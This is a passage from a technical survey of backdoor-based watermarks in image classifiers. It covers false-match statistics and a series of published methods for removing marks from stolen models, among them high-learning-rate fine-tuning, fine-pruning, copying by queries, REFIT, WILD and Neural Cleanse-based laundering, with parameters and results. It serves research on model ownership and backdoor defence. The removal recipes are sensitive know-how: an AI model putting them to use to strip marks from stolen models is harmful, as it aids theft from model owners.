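There was reason to doubt persistency from the start, because a marked model already contains everything it learned from the ordinary images. A thief who fine-tunes it therefore has a large head start over someone who begins with random weights. Persistency requires that no procedure can remove the backdoor and keep this head start. It would be refuted by a single method, needing little compute, that removed the backdoor from marked models but could not train a network from scratch. In *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based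 Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019) noted that the persistency claim was "not supported with proofs", and they removed the marks without knowing the triggers.

### How many matches are enough

The verifier's evidence is a count of matches, so we need to know how many an unmarked model would produce by chance. With ten classes, the owner's random label for a trigger agrees with the model's answer one time in ten. The number of matches X among |T| triggers then follows a binomial distribution. For 100 triggers the expected number is 10, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The probability of at least m matches is

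$$\Pr[X \ge m] = \sum_{k=m}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{100-k}.$$

| Matches required, out of 100 | Probability that an unmarked model passes |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 500 |
| 30 | about 1 in 41 million |
| 95 | about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |

The last row is the test with ε = 0.05. It is far stricter than necessary to protect honest developers, since a threshold of 30 would already make a false match very unlikely. A strict threshold also makes removal easier. A thief needs to spoil only six triggers to get below 95 matches, but 71 to get below 30.

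This calculation holds even if the suspect model's outputs aren't random, because the trigger labels were assigned at random. An unmarked model that classifies all 100 abstract images as "bird" still matches only about ten of them, because only about ten were assigned that label. In Zhang and colleagues' schemes, every trigger has the same label, so if that label were "bird", the same model would match all 100. An owner who uses a single label therefore cannot rely on the binomial formula and has to check how unmarked models respond to the triggers.

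The formula also assumes that the claimant drew the labels at random. Someone who knew that most classifiers label a certain kind of abstract image "bird" could commit to that label in advance, and it would match the outputs of models they had never seen more often than chance. Adi and colleagues exclude this by assuming that models label such images randomly. A trusted authority, like the one Fu and Li proposed for latent watermarks, could issue the labels instead.

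Adi and colleagues wanted the probability of a false claim to be at most 2⁻ⁿ, where n is a security level that the owner chooses, and asked how many triggers this takes. The answer they printed is

$$|T| > \frac{n \ln 2}{\frac{1}{|L|} + \varepsilon - 1},$$

where |L| is the number of classes. This cannot be right. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.05 − 1 = −0.85, so the formula only requires the number of triggers to exceed a negative number.

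The correct bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite. It limits the probability that the average of |T| independent yes-or-no outcomes exceeds its expected value by s or more:

$$\Pr\left[\frac{X}{|T|} - \frac{1}{|L|} \ge s\right] \le e^{-2|T|s^2}.$$

To pass, a false claimant needs a share of at least 1 − ε, where chance gives 1/|L|. The gap is therefore s = 1 − ε − 1/|L|. Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 2⁻ⁿ and taking logarithms gives

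$$|T| \ge \frac{n \ln 2}{2\left(1 - \varepsilon - \frac{1}{|L|}\right)^2}.$$

For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and ten classes, this is 69.3 / (2 × 0.85²) = 47.97, so 48 triggers are enough. The mistake does not invalidate the experiments, which used 100 triggers.

### What the experiments measured

Adi and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, on the similar but harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on ImageNet. The mark had little effect on accuracy:

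| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on test images | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
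| ImageNet | Marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

The unmarked models behaved as the binomial calculation predicts. Seven matches on CIFAR-10 is one standard deviation below the expected ten.

The researchers then tried to remove the mark with four kinds of fine-tuning. They retrained either the output layer alone or the whole network, starting with either the existing output layer or one with random weights. The attacker had as much data as the owner had used for training and made as many passes through it. Models trained with the mark from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy in all four tests. Marks added after training never did better and sometimes did much worse. On CIFAR-100, their trigger accuracy fell dramatically when the researchers replaced the output layer and retrained the whole network. An owner who wants a durable mark therefore has to plan for it before training.

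Adi and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of data and time but a small learning rate (the step size η). The owner's training began at a rate of 0.1 and reduced it tenfold after every 20 passes, ending at 0.001, and all the fine-tuning used that final rate. A fully trained network already makes few errors on its training images, so the gradients are small, and multiplying them by 0.001 moves the weights very little. The attacker's data does not include the triggers, so fine-tuning weakens the network's learned responses to them only as a side effect of other changes, and small steps weaken them little. The tests therefore show that the mark survives fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Later experiments with higher rates had very different results.

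The researchers also imitated a thief who adds a mark of their own. They trained 100 new triggers into a model that had carried the owner's mark from the start of training, then applied the same gentle fine-tuning. The original triggers survived, while accuracy on the new ones dropped significantly. A judge could use this difference to work out which mark came first, but only if the owner had marked the model from the start, because otherwise both marks would have been added after training.

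Transfer learning, in which someone adapts a model to a new task, weakened the watermarks more. After the researchers adapted models to STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes, trigger accuracy was 72 per cent for the CIFAR-10 model and 62 per cent for the CIFAR-100 model. When they adapted the ImageNet model to CIFAR-10, its trigger accuracy fell to 24 per cent.

How bad these results are depends on the threshold. All three models would fail a test that required 95 matches out of 100 triggers, but their matches are still overwhelming evidence of copying when compared with chance. An unmarked ten-class model would reach 72 matches by chance less than once in 10⁴⁸ attempts. The same is true of 24 matches for an unmarked model with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which would average one match per 1,000 triggers by chance.

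However, the owner could not have collected this evidence through a public interface. A model adapted to a new task usually has a new output layer with different classes, so it can no longer give the owner's labels. Adi and colleagues saved the original output layer and put it back for the test. Doing this with a suspect model requires the values that feed into its output layer, which an ordinary prediction service does not return. For models that a thief has adapted to other tasks, the trigger test therefore loses the advantage over weight watermarks that it was invented to provide.

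### Marking a dataset

The owner of a dataset can use the same mechanism without training a model. *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) proposed adding triggers to some of the images before publishing them, so that anyone who trains on the data in the usual way plants the backdoor in their own model. In *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (2022), Li, Zhu and colleagues put a pattern on 10 per cent of the images and gave those images the same label. On CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the trained models assigned the chosen label to more than 94 per cent of new images with the pattern. To test a suspect model, the owner takes 100 images and compares the probability of the chosen label with and without the pattern. The evidence was very strong when the model returned probabilities, but when it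 returned only labels, the p-value (the probability of such a result if the model had not used the data) was as high as 0.018 in some ImageNet tests.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, object that p-values of this kind have no firm basis, because nobody has proved that an honest model's probabilities would stay within the limits the test assumes. Their alternative resembles Adi and colleagues' trigger set. They generate images of pure noise, draw a random label for each, and use the binomial test. Because a user would notice noise images in the dataset, they leave those out and slightly alter ordinary, correctly labelled images, so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction as training on the noise images would.

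When one ImageNet picture in a thousand was altered and the suspect used the same type of network and training recipe as the owner, the secret label was among the model's top ten guesses for 87.5 per cent of the noise images, compared with 1 per cent by chance. When both the network type and the recipe differed, the figure was only about 10 per cent. Dataset owners face this problem because, unlike model owners, they don't control the training and have to guess how other people will do it.

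A marked dataset also plants the backdoor in models trained by people with permission to use it. If the pattern leaks, anyone can use it to make those models fail predictably. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, reduce the danger by making the pattern cause scattered errors instead of one chosen answer. *Domain Watermark* (2023) avoids planting errors by training models to correctly classify certain difficult images that models trained on other data get wrong.

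## 2018 to 2020: removal without knowing the trigger

To plant a backdoor-based watermark, an owner trains the model on a loss with two parts, one for ordinary images and one for triggers. A thief who trains the stolen model further on ordinary images uses only the first part of the loss. This new loss is the same whether or not the model still gives the owner's chosen answers to the triggers, so the parameters that carry those answers may drift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task and then on another usually gets worse at the first.

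The size of the training steps governs how far the parameters drift. Write L_O for the loss on ordinary images and L_T for the loss on the triggers, and suppose the owner's training has settled at a point where their sum is flat. The two gradients then cancel, so ∇L_O = −∇L_T. If the thief's loss is also L_O, their first step moves the parameters by −η∇L_O, which equals η∇L_T. To a first approximation, the trigger loss changes by

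$$\Delta L_T \approx \nabla L_T \cdot \eta \nabla L_T = \eta \, \lVert \nabla L_T \rVert^2 .$$

This is never negative, so the first step tends to weaken the watermark. But a fully trained network has tiny gradients, so the damage is negligible when the learning rate η is small. Large steps move the parameters beyond the range where this approximation holds. Training on ordinary images restores the network's normal answers to them, but not the watermark answers the owner trained it to give.

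### A higher learning rate

Adi and colleagues found that marks survived fine-tuning, but they used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. Chen, Wang and colleagues suspected that the steps were too small to remove the marks. In *REFIT* (2021, first circulated in 2019), they marked CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models in the same way and fine-tuned them, starting at a learning rate of 0.00001 and doubling it after every 20 passes through the data.

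A learning rate of about 0.001 changed almost nothing. The effect became noticeable near 0.005, but trigger accuracy fell far enough to count as removal only at higher rates. Each time the rate doubled, accuracy on ordinary images dropped and then recovered within the next 20 passes, while trigger accuracy kept falling.

A thief can use this pattern without having any triggers to test. They choose a starting learning rate high enough to visibly lower the model's ordinary accuracy in the first few steps, then gradually reduce it as the accuracy recovers. If the rate is too high, the model also loses what it learned from the owner's ordinary images, and the thief might as well have trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues found that a starting rate of about 0.05, fifty times the rate in the 2018 tests, worked reasonably well in all their experiments.

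### Cutting out idle neurons

Fine-tuning cannot directly change some parts of a network at any learning rate. In many image classifiers, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. If the sum is negative for every ordinary image, the neuron always outputs zero during fine-tuning. Small changes to its incoming weights then have no effect on the loss, and neither do changes to its outgoing weights, which only multiply that zero. All these weights therefore have a gradient of zero, so gradient descent does not change them.

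The backdoors in *BadNets* relied on neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found the same pattern in backdoored networks for recognising faces and spoken digits. They were trying to protect customers from sabotaged networks, but a thief can use their method to remove a watermark.

The method begins with pruning. The user runs clean inputs through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes the neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean inputs nor triggers, so the network behaves as before. The next ones respond only to triggers, so removing them disables the backdoor. Eventually the user reaches neurons that the ordinary task needs, and stops when accuracy falls below a chosen limit. The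 user then fine-tunes the pruned network to recover the lost accuracy.

In the three networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the backdoor's success rate fell sharply only after they had removed between 68 and 82 per cent of the layer's neurons. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level. The full method gave these results:

| Network | Backdoor success before | After fine-tuning alone | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, before and after fine-pruning |
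|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic-sign result understates how well removal would work against a watermark. That backdoor counted as successful if the model gave any wrong answer, whereas a watermark's owner needs the model to give particular labels.

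A watermark can survive the pruning step if its triggers activate the same neurons as ordinary images. Liu and colleagues showed how an attacker can arrange this. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the idle neurons back as decoys, with their biases lowered to keep them inactive. Pruning removes the decoys first. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23 per cent before the backdoor began to fail. A watermark owner could do the same, since they control all of training.

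However, fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor that shares neurons with the ordinary task, because those neurons now have gradients, so training changes their weights. Fine-pruning reduced the new backdoor's success rate to zero for faces and spoken digits, and from 89.9 to 36.6 per cent for traffic signs.

Marks made from abstract images seem to resist pruning even when the owner takes no special precautions. Chen and colleagues pruned a marked CIFAR-10 network until its accuracy had fallen from 93.7 to 90.7 per cent, and it still gave the owner's label for 65 per cent of the triggers. On CIFAR-100, the network still gave the owner's label for 71 per cent of the triggers after pruning had cut its accuracy from 74.5 to 53.3 per cent. Fine-tuning the pruned networks with the higher of their learning rates then gave about the same results as fine-tuning unpruned networks, so the pruning had contributed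 little.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning can also fail, because an attacker might find parameters from which further training settles at a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly destroy the backdoor, but as the noise increases, fine-tuning approaches training from scratch.

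### Copying the model by asking it questions

An attacker can also avoid reusing the marked weights. Shafieinejad and colleagues tested an attack that needs only black-box access to the marked model. The attacker collects images of the right general kind, labels them with the marked model's answers, and trains a new network on them from random weights. The attacker doesn't need the owner's training data, the correct labels or the triggers.

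The researchers also set a stricter standard for success than failing the owner's test. They counted a mark as fully removed only if

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\,\#\{x \in T : f(x) = T_L(x)\} \;\le\; \frac{1}{|L|} + \epsilon,$$

where the left side is the trigger accuracy, |L| is the number of classes and ε is small. The copy must also be nearly as accurate as the original.

They tested logo, noise and abstract-image marks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In each case they gave half the training images to the owner and half to the attacker. On MNIST, copying reduced trigger accuracy from nearly 100 per cent to between 8.5 and 9.6 per cent, and test accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points. The CIFAR-10 results, with the times for a second attack that uses the weights, were:

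| Mark | Owner's training time | Trigger accuracy of the copy | Time to copy | Time with access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 166 min | 8.1% | 244 min | 20 min |
| Noise | 178 min | 3.4% | 208 min | 20 min |
| Abstract images | 112 min | 20% | 158 min | 33 min |

The copies lost up to 3.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The abstract-image mark also fell short of the researchers' own standard, since an unmarked model would match 20 or more of 100 random labels only about once in 500 attempts. Matching 20 labels is weak evidence of copying compared with matching all 100, but it is above chance.

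The attacks took only 20,000 to 30,000 queries. The IBM group had argued that copying a large model would take a prohibitive number, citing an earlier attack that needed about 100 queries per parameter. The networks in these experiments had more than a million parameters. A thief needs fewer queries because the copy only has to give similar answers, which many sets of parameters can do. Shafieinejad and colleagues concluded that a service could not easily protect itself by limiting each customer's queries.

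### Why a copy loses the mark

The copy learns about the marked model only from that model's answers to the thief's queries. If the owner had drawn different random labels for the same abstract trigger images, and the marked model had still answered every query the same way, the same training procedure would have produced an identical copy. The copy's answers to those images therefore cannot depend on which labels the owner drew, and on average they will match one label in ten.

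If some of the queries resemble the triggers, the marked model's answers may reveal part of the backdoor, and the copy will learn it. The mark can also affect answers to ordinary images. When the trigger was a logo or a noise pattern, the owner in these experiments relabelled a tenth of the training images as a single class, which then made up nearly a fifth of the training data. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that a marked model with mediocre accuracy favours this overrepresented class and that the copy learns to do the same. They found that copies kept less of the mark when the marked model was more accurate, which is a problem for owners, who want both an accurate model and a durable mark.

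Distillation often uses the model's full output scores because they carry more information than the top label. When Chen and colleagues trained on these scores, the resulting model tended to have a higher trigger accuracy than when they used only the labels, but it was no more accurate on ordinary images. A thief trying to remove the watermark would therefore do better to use only the labels.

### Shrinking the weights

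An attacker who has the model's file can save time by starting from the marked weights. In the white-box attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues, the attacker first trains with a penalty on large weights (regularisation), then fine-tunes without the triggers to recover accuracy. The marked model again supplies the labels.

If the penalty is (α/2)‖θ‖², each step of gradient descent becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow (1 - \eta\alpha)\,\theta_i - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

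The gradient counteracts the shrinking only for weights that help classify the ordinary images. A weight that serves only the triggers shrinks by the same factor at every step. If ηα is 0.001, it falls to 37 per cent of its original value after 1,000 steps and to 5 per cent after 3,000. The penalty therefore shrinks the weights of the idle neurons that ordinary fine-tuning leaves alone, and the attacker does not have to identify those neurons.

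On MNIST, this attack took between 0.6 and 2.1 minutes to match the accuracy of the black-box copies. On CIFAR-10, it was also much faster than copying, but only if the thief accepted the same loss of accuracy as the copies had. Reducing the loss to one point or less took between 123 and 190 minutes. For the abstract-image mark, this was longer than the owner had spent training the model.

The researchers also helped the attacker by ending the shrinking phase when trigger accuracy reached about 10 per cent, which a thief without the triggers could not have measured. A cautious thief could shrink the weights for longer, losing some accuracy or time, but the published times are for a thief who knows when to stop.

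### Detecting the mark

The third attack could supply that missing signal. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell marked models from unmarked ones. Its inputs were the weights and biases of a model's first layer and the average activation of each layer on ordinary images.

For logo marks on MNIST, the classifier trained on 294 models for 50 seconds and then classified all 33 test models correctly. For noise marks, training on 113 models for 3.5 seconds was enough for a perfect result. Plots of the models' first layer showed why. The average weights differed visibly between models with and without a logo mark, and the average biases differed between models with and without a noise mark.

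To build such a classifier, the attacker must know how the owner embeds marks and train many accurate models for the same task. An MNIST model takes about three minutes to train, so training 300 takes about 15 hours. Like the detectors for weight watermarks, the method is impractical for models that require a lot of compute to train.

### REFIT: removal with less data

Shafieinejad and colleagues gave the attacker as many images as the owner had, while Chen and colleagues studied an attacker with far fewer. With 20 per cent of the CIFAR-100 training images, fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed the watermarks but reduced accuracy by about five percentage points, because the model also lost part of what it had learned from the other 80 per cent. REFIT adds two techniques to limit this loss.

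One is elastic weight consolidation, which other researchers had developed in 2017 to help a network learn a new task without losing an old one. It estimates how much each parameter matters to the old task and penalises changes in proportion. The estimate for parameter i is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim f_{\theta^*}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log f_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\bigg|_{\theta=\theta^*}\right)^{2}\right],$$

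where θ* is the set of parameters before fine-tuning and f_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y. F_i is large if a small change to the parameter would noticeably alter the model's confidence in its own answers. The attacker then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

If λ = 20 and two parameters have F values of 1 and 0.001, moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss, while moving the second by 0.1 adds only 0.0001. Training can therefore change the second parameter with almost no penalty.

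In principle, the attacker should compute F from the owner's training data, which they don't have. REFIT uses the attacker's own images instead, and this helps the attacker. The images contain no triggers, so F is close to zero for parameters that matter only to the triggers, and the penalty does little to keep those parameters from changing.

The other technique is to add unlabelled images, which anyone can download in large numbers, and label them with the marked model. The images need not belong to the model's classes. If they don't, the labels may not describe them meaningfully, but they still show how the marked model behaves, so training to match them helps preserve its ordinary abilities.

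Chen and colleagues tested REFIT on several kinds of watermark, including abstract images, for which they measured accuracy after removal. The ImageNet32 models used 500 classes from that dataset, a version of ImageNet with very small pictures.

| Dataset and accuracy of the marked model | Share of labelled data | Trained from scratch | High learning rate only | With weight consolidation | With unlabelled images |
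|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 93.63% | 20% | 87.40% | 91.19% | 91.85% | 92.41% |
| | 80% | 93.01% | 93.93% | 93.85% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100, 73.37% | 20% | 56.72% | 68.55% | 69.91% | 71.02% |
| | 80% | 71.71% | 73.61% | 74.00% | 73.70% |
| ImageNet32, 60.04% | 10% | 36.06% | 50.76% | 52.02% | 53.87% |
| | 50% | 53.58% | 57.86% | 58.50% | 58.51% |

Using both techniques together on ImageNet32 raised accuracy to 55.16 per cent with a tenth of the labelled data and to 59.12 per cent with half of it. An attacker with no labelled images could still reach 90.48 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

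Removal cut trigger accuracy from 100 per cent to below 20 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 3 per cent on ImageNet32, whatever the amount of data. The researchers had chosen these limits so that none of ten unmarked models exceeded them, but the limits are higher than chance. On CIFAR-100, an unmarked model should match about one random label in a hundred, and would match ten in a hundred only about once in 13 million attempts. A model just under the limit would count as unmarked in this study but could still give strong evidence to an owner whose triggers were randomly labelled.

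REFIT also worked when the thief adapted the model to a new task. Adi and colleagues had found that a CIFAR-10 model adapted to STL-10 kept 72 per cent of its trigger answers when they restored the original output layer. Chen and colleagues reduced this to below 20 per cent by using a high learning rate. The adapted model was 82.83 per cent accurate, compared with 82.89 per cent without an attempt to remove the mark.

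### Covering parts of the picture

A thief using REFIT has to choose a suitable learning rate without being able to check the triggers. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called WILD that is meant to depend less on this choice. A trigger such as a logo or a noise pattern covers part of an otherwise normal picture, so the thief makes ten copies of each image they have, fills a random rectangle in each copy with noise, and fine-tunes the model to give the usual answer anyway.

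This alone did not remove the marks reliably. WILD therefore also compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which summarise what the network has found in the picture, for the clean and the altered images. The full loss is

$$L_{aug} + \beta \, D\big(G(x_{clean}),\, G(x_{aug})\big),$$

where L_aug is the loss on the altered images, G gives the layer's outputs, D measures how far apart two sets of outputs are, and β sets the strength of the comparison. A trigger works by producing large activations that overwhelm the response to the rest of the picture. Training the layer to respond in the same way with and without a strange patch weakens that effect, even though the attacker's patches look nothing like the owner's trigger.

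With 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training data and one common choice of D, WILD gave these results:

| Mark | Accuracy before and after | Trigger accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 91.31%, 89.81% | 8.04% |
| Noise | 90.64%, 90.46% | 1.39% |
| Abstract images | 91.69%, 88.93% | 16% |

Abstract-image watermarks were the hardest to remove, and removing them reduced accuracy the most. This fits the reasoning behind the method, because the trigger is the whole picture, with no normal image underneath for the network to recover. Liu and colleagues gave all the abstract images the same label, so the 16 per cent cannot be compared directly with a chance rate of one in ten.

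The method became unreliable with less data. With 10 per cent of the training images, trigger accuracy for the corner square was still 97.42 per cent after one version of the method and 47.94 per cent after another. A third version, which used a separate network to compare the outputs, removed the mark but reduced the model's accuracy to 86.16 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also reported that WILD outperformed REFIT. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of the data, all the abstract-image answers survived REFIT at the lowest learning rate they tested. At five times that rate, 22 per cent survived, but accuracy was more than four points below the original. This confirms that the learning rate matters, but the comparison may be unfair to REFIT because they ran it with a different training algorithm, which rescales each step, and so could not use the rates its designers recommended. Some of their results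 were also erratic. At the lowest rate, REFIT removed the corner-square watermark with 10 per cent of the data but left it almost intact with 20 per cent.

### Could the thief have trained their own model?

The methods make different demands on the thief:

| Method | Access | Images | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Weights | A clean labelled set | A few minutes for the networks tested |
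| Copying by query | Answers only | 20,000–30,000, unlabelled | 1.2 to 1.5 times the owner's training time on CIFAR-10 |
| Shrinking and fine-tuning | Weights | The same, unlabelled | 11 to 29 per cent of the owner's time on CIFAR-10, or more for higher accuracy |
| REFIT | Weights | Part of a labelled set, or unlabelled images only | Usually no more than 20 passes through the data |
| WILD | Weights | About 20 per cent of a labelled set | Further training on ten altered copies of each image |

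Before most of these attacks appeared, Guo and Potkonjak, who proposed a logo-based mark in 2018, had argued that an attacker with enough resources to retrain a stolen model "would have built a model on their own". Shafieinejad and colleagues replied that this ignores the work of preparing data. Their copying attack takes longer than the owner's training, but the attacker doesn't have to label the images because the marked model does so. They cite an industry survey in which data scientists reported spending about 80 per cent of their time preparing data.

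The REFIT results support each side under different conditions. A thief with 80 per cent of the CIFAR-100 labels gains only about two points by stealing the model, which is hardly worth the legal risk, but a thief with 20 per cent gains 14 points. On ImageNet32, a thief who has a tenth of the labels and uses both REFIT techniques gains 19 points. The defenders' argument holds only for an attacker who already has a large labelled dataset.

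Chen and colleagues also trained new networks from random weights on unlabelled images, using labels assigned by the watermarked model. Without any labelled data, this produced 90.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost as much as REFIT achieved from the stolen weights. On ImageNet32 it produced 21.46 per cent, against 51.68 per cent for REFIT. A thief can therefore reproduce most of a model's accuracy on an easy task from its answers alone. Keeping the weights private protects the owner considerably more on a harder task, at least when the unlabelled images come from other classes.

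### What later tests confirmed

These figures come from small image classifiers, and each group chose its own watermarks, settings and standard of removal. Two later studies compared the attacks under common conditions. In one, Lukas and colleagues found that none of the eleven schemes they tested withstood every attack. They also found that no single earlier attack removed every watermark, but that combinations of attacks did so while keeping accuracy high.

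Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, applied eleven schemes to five datasets, producing 55 marked models. Their attacker had the weights, half of the test images and unrelated pictures for the marked model to label. They counted an attack as successful only if accuracy fell by no more than five points.

Lee and colleagues' results support the earlier finding that pruning alone is weak. Pruning brought trigger accuracy below 80 per cent in only seven of the 55 models. Fine-tuning did so in 36, including many whose watermark designers had reported that the marks survived it. They concluded that the designers had tested fine-tuning with settings that were too gentle, as Chen and colleagues had found for the learning rate.

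Many of these watermarks were only damaged. If the owner needs only 10 per cent of the triggers to match, the number of models that fail after fine-tuning falls from 36 to 19. On CIFAR-10, watermarks that used abstract images as triggers still produced 60 per cent of their assigned answers after fine-tuning and 24 per cent after copying. An unmarked model would match 24 of 100 random labels only about once in 25,000 attempts, so the owner would still have had evidence of ownership. Attacks also reduced accuracy more when there were more classes. Copying worked poorly on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class version of ImageNet because the copies were too inaccurate to be useful.

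One of the IBM group's watermarks, made from unrelated images that all have the same label, held up much better than the 2019 experiments would suggest. After fine-tuning, its trigger accuracy was above 92 per cent on all five datasets. It even survived copying on CIFAR-10, where the copy's trigger accuracy was 95 per cent. This is probably because the marked model had learned to give the owner's label to many kinds of unfamiliar picture. The attacker's queries included pictures from outside the model's classes, so the copy would have learned the same rule from some of the answers.

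The watermark was much weaker against an attacker who knew which scheme the owner had used. Lee and colleagues trained a network to generate substitute triggers, then fine-tuned the marked model to give random other answers to them. On CIFAR-10, the marked model's accuracy on the owner's real triggers fell to 17 per cent.

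## 2019 to 2023: reconstructing the trigger, or refusing to answer it

General fine-tuning may or may not disturb a backdoor. A thief who knew the trigger could attack the backdoor directly by training the model to produce correct outputs when the trigger is present. The thief doesn't know the trigger, but the model's weights encode the response to it. Trigger inversion uses gradient descent to search for an input that produces that response.

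### The smallest pattern that works

Wang, Yao and colleagues developed the method that most later work builds on in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They wanted to help people who had obtained a sabotaged model, in which a trigger such as a yellow square causes pictures of any class to be classified as one target class. A pattern that made an ordinary model label every picture a "speed limit" sign would have to cover much of the picture, but in a model with a backdoor to that class, the pattern only has to be as large as the trigger. The target class should therefore be the one that needs an unusually small pattern.

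The user tests every class in turn with a set of clean images. For each class, the program looks for a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. The mask determines how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where i and j are the pixel's position and c is the colour channel. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2, the pattern has 1 and the mask has 0.5, the new brightness is 0.6. A real sticker covers a pixel or leaves it alone, but the values in between let gradient descent adjust the mask gradually.

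The search minimises

$$\sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|,$$

where y_t is the class under test, ℓ is the usual classification loss and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The first term rewards a pattern that sends every image to class t, and the second rewards a small one. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern still works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

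This gives one mask size s_t per class. To decide whether a size is abnormal, Wang and colleagues compute an anomaly index:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{median}_i\,|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}.$$

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. The program flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

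Suppose a model has seven classes and the mask sizes are 12, 60, 64, 70, 72, 78 and 82. The median is 70, and the distances from it are 58, 10, 6, 0, 2, 8 and 12. The median of those distances is 8, so the denominator is 11.9. The first class has an index of 58 / 11.9 = 4.9, so the program flags it. The second has an index of only 0.8.

The index was above 3 for all six backdoored models tested and below 2 for their clean versions. The program also flagged 23 classes that had no backdoor in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. That is about as many as expected, since a normal distribution would put 29 of 1,283 values more than two standard deviations below the average. Such false alarms would barely hinder a thief, who can retrain the model against every flagged pattern.

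The recovered patterns differed from the real triggers. For a square of 16 pixels in a digit classifier, the recovered mask had a size of 12. For a square of 3,481 pixels in a face-recognition model, the mask had a size of 311 and appeared elsewhere in the picture. But the recovered patterns activated the same neurons as the real triggers, which is what matters for removal. In the second-to-last layer, the 1 per cent of neurons most closely associated with the real trigger were enough to produce the backdoor, and the recovered patterns also activated them strongly.

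The user can then remove the backdoor by pruning the neurons that respond to the recovered pattern, whereas fine-pruning removes neurons that are idle on clean images. Another method, called unlearning, adds the recovered pattern to clean images and trains the model on them with their correct labels.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones, plus a random sample for comparison.

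### Laundering a marked model

*Neural Network Laundering* (Aiken, Kim and Woo, 2020) turned this defence into an attack on watermarks. The attacker assumes that every stolen model is marked, and so doesn't need the anomaly index to prove that a mark exists.

The attacker first recovers a candidate pattern for each class and adds the patterns to their own images. They run the images through the network with and without the patterns and compare each neuron's average activation. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, they set the neuron's incoming weights to zero. In convolutional layers, they do the same to whole channels. Finally, they retrain the network on the clean images and the patterned ones with correct labels.

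Watermarks made from unrelated pictures take an extra step to remove, because a handwritten digit, for example, has no correct label in a classifier of animals and vehicles. The attacker uses the anomaly index to find the class least likely to carry the watermark, then trains the network to assign that class to the recovered masks on their own.

Aiken and colleagues tested this on the IBM group's three kinds of mark and on Adi and colleagues' abstract images. The attacker had only 0.6 per cent as many images as the owner for the IBM marks, or about 40 per class, and 10.8 per cent as many for the abstract images. The last column gives the highest trigger accuracy that an unmarked model reached, which the researchers used as the limit for successful removal.

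| Model and mark | Accuracy before and after | Trigger accuracy after | Unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 99.90%, 98.34% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, noise | 99.86%, 97.45% | 0.07% | 6% |
| MNIST, unrelated picture | 99.92%, 98.33% | 15% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 90.24%, 87.65% | 1.4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 89.01%, 84.14% | 0.5% | 4% |
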